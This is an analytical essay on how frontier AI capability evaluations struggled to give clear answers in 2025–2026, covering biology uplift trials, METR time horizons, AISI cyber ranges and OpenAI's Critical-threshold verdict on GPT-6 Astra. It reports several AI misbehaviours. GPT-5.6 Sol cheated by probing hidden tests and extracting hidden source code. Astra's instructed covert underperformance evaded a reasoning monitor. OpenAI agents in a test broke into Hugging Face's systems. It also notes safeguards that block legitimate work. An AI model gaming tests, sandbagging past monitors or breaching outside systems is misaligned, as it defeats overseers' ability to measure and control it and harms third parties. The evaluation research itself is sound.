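The best public evidence on whether models help novices in a real laboratory came nine months later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus.

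The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the study had only about a 36 percent chance of finding a statistically significant effect if models truly doubled the odds of success. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 300 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

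Other results leaned towards some benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was significant when the analysis included everyone. It also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models reducing the success rate to models more than doubling it.

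The trial can't show that ASL-3 was a false alarm, even though the models tested included the Opus 4 series. The participants were ordinary novices rather than determined attackers, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. But they also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make success harder in reality.

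The trial is evidence against treating written test scores as a measure of practical help. Models were already beating experts on biology benchmarks, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated how many participants would finish, especially in the group with models. They predicted 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the model group.

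A trial like this is close to the best evaluation currently available for biological weapons capabilities, and it still did not give a clear answer. It was also slow, with the last session in August 2025 and the paper published in February 2026, when newer models were already available. A developer could run a larger trial on each new model, but it would have to delay the model's release for months or accept that the results describe an older model.

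### OpenAI's biology tests

OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Its framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for this level. Astra scored above the chosen mark on three, but OpenAI thought two of these might have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, it treated the model as High, and it said further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

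On one test, the result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 63 percent of the 60 questions correctly, below the mark of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. Astra got 38 questions right and declined 16, so it would have reached the mark if it knew the answers to ten of those 16. Counting refusals as correct is a sensible way to avoid missing a capability, but it shows only what the model might know. Testing a version without refusal training would be more informative, and OpenAI did use such versions in its tests for the Critical level.

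The Critical level in biology covers models that could help experts create new threats or do all the work themselves. Astra did not exceed the mark on any of the four current tests. Its closest result was 0.528 against a mark of 0.6, almost the same as the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are fairly clear if the marks are in the right place. OpenAI set the marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts and admitted that this was difficult. The forecasts for the laboratory trial show how far off such judgements can be, though a mark for a written or computational test may be easier to judge than a success rate among novices.

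OpenAI also found a problem that affects all of Astra's low scores. It told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, the monitor caught none. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert underperformance reliably. Astra was following instructions, and it didn't hide anything when OpenAI told it only that its reasoning was monitored. So the experiment isn't evidence that Astra deliberately underperformed on the biology tests, but it means that Astra could have done so without the monitor detecting it.

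### When the tasks run out

Evaluators have struggled to find tasks long enough to measure models that work on their own. In May 2026, METR said that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A month later, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results.

The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

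| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range METR trusts |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is that high because excluding the attempts that involved cheating also removed all the data from several of the longest tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

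Each way of counting measures something slightly different. A model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it honestly. Counting its attempt as a failure assumes that it can't, which could cause the test to miss a real capability, while counting it as a success assumes that it can. The choice mattered much less seven months earlier, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate for that model by about half, compared with about 24-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also said of the earlier model that even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what METR's two danger scenarios required. The usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol below 20 hours, and the other two ways of counting put it far above.

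METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

By a rough calculation, the lowest figure fits the trend best. AISI estimated from METR's data that the length of software tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If the 50 percent horizon grew at the same rate, it would have risen from 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025 to between 8 and 9 hours in June 2026. Reaching 71 hours would have required almost five doublings in those seven months.

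This is reasonable evidence, but it can't serve every purpose of testing a new model. One purpose is to find out whether progress has broken from its trend. If evaluators use the trend to decide which test result to believe, a real break would look like a measurement error. The other benchmarks provide some protection against this, though METR depended on the developer for them.

The trend has also been hard to estimate. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A developer that needed a year's warning would have allowed for 1.5 doublings under the November estimate and about 2.5 under the February one, which might still have been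 too few.

AISI can still estimate these time horizons only because it limits the models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to estimate a time horizon. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

OpenAI had to replace some of its own tests for AI research because models had nearly mastered one set and another contained problems that nobody could have solved under test conditions. The replacements include 41 real bugs from the company's experiments that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them. OpenAI judged this result to be below its threshold for the High level of self-improvement, the lower of the two levels.

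Better testing methods would make the results much clearer. METR pointed out that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators could close loopholes in the tasks, reword the instructions and run the tests again. They also need longer tasks, but building these and timing human experts on them is expensive.

A wide margin also keeps the trigger within the range that evaluators can measure. In the earlier example, a developer worried about 64-hour tasks set its trigger at 4 hours. METR can't reliably tell a 64-hour model from a 30-hour one, but it can tell that GPT-5.6 Sol is past 4 hours, since even the lowest of its three confidence intervals starts at 5 hours. That developer would already have acted and wouldn't need to know which of the three figures was right.

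### The 32-step network

Cyber tests can produce a clearer positive result than the others, because software can check whether an attack worked. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours.

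In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six between the Mythos Preview versions could easily be due to chance.

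These successes came in a simulation that gave the attacker access to the network at the start, had no defenders, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI is now building simulations with active defences, partly because tests on undefended networks will soon be too easy to show differences between leading models.

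So even this clear result couldn't settle whether a model had reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, which is about well-protected targets.

### How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra

Before any of its models had reached the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new one could. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. The next level, Critical, applies if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

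The company's decisions about Astra took less than a month:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out the Critical level | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and monitored all use of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | Astra might be at the Critical level | Kept many Astra workloads and its largest planned training run on hold |
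| 1 September | Astra had reached the Critical level | Said it would limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first |
| 3 September | The safeguards were sufficient | Released Astra to a wider public |

OpenAI's 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), says the company reached its conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days.

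The standard tests weren't enough. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new version of the test that OpenAI built from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

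The strongest evidence came from experts who had Astra attack widely used software and weren't allowed to offer it ideas. Astra broke out of a web browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a protected operating system within 12 hours.

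The outside testing company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in favour of caution, though it could have used these results to argue that Astra was still below the threshold. Its definition says "many" systems and flaws "of all severity levels", and its own experts had demonstrated attacks on only one browser and one operating system. Karnofsky's account of pressure inside a company would predict the opposite decision, though by then the finding no longer had much effect on OpenAI's plans. OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards, and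 it released the model two days later.

### Did the commitment work?

The case is the best available example of an if-then commitment working on uncertain evidence. OpenAI's doubts on 7 August were enough for it to stop some work, and it had 25 days to strengthen and test its safeguards before it declared the threshold reached. The measures had drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards can also mistakenly stop customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

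But the capability tests were not the only reason OpenAI slowed down. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and cited both the break-in and the early results on Astra as reasons. Without the break-in, the same test results might have led to a weaker response.

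The incident also exposed a gap in protection below the Critical threshold. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had designated no earlier model Critical, so the harm came from models it hadn't classified at that level. OpenAI later said it believed, from retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but those safeguards apparently didn't cover the test in which the agents were running. A more accurate capability test wouldn't have closed that gap, but applying the strict controls at the High level, including to internal tests, might have.

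It is also debatable whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until Critical-standard safeguards have been specified. In August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra but continued smaller-scale training and testing under stricter controls. It could reply that it hadn't yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and that it was specifying the safeguards as it went. Both points are fair, but they show how much OpenAI's compliance depends on when it makes the formal finding. A rule that treated "cannot rule out" as equivalent to "reached", as Anthropic's did in 2025, would have left less room for argument.

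Better tests might have given OpenAI the warning a few weeks earlier if it had run them on earlier versions of Astra. A wider margin would probably have helped more. OpenAI spent August moving its research onto isolated systems and extending its monitoring, when it already had a model that might be Critical. If it had begun that work when its models reached High in February, it might have avoided much of the disruption.

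Now that Astra has been declared Critical, OpenAI depends on its safeguards working. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past the model's refusals, and OpenAI relies on classifiers, account checks and later investigation to stop those. These layers need testing too, and it is again hard to show that no way around them exists.

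### Since October 2026

The release of GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's second model to meet the Critical cyber threshold, was much less dramatic. Help Net Security reported it on 27 October. Terra keeps the protections built for Astra, and OpenAI made it available to all its paying users and to developers. OpenAI says Terra matches Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. That test doesn't measure cyberattacks, but falling prices matter for any claim that a given budget is too small for misuse.

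OpenAI also held back a more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) says the company does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. At each stage it assesses the model together with its safeguards, and it wants stronger evidence that the model behaves as intended. Capability results still inform the decision, but OpenAI can now hold back a model that hasn't crossed a new threshold.

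Around 1 December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide thresholds, with developers required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they suggested defining the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

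Perplexity has some of the same advantages as effective compute. Developers can measure it easily and precisely on every model, and it doesn't run out of hard tasks as METR's test did. But it doesn't directly measure any dangerous ability, so someone would still have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but it calculated the figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.
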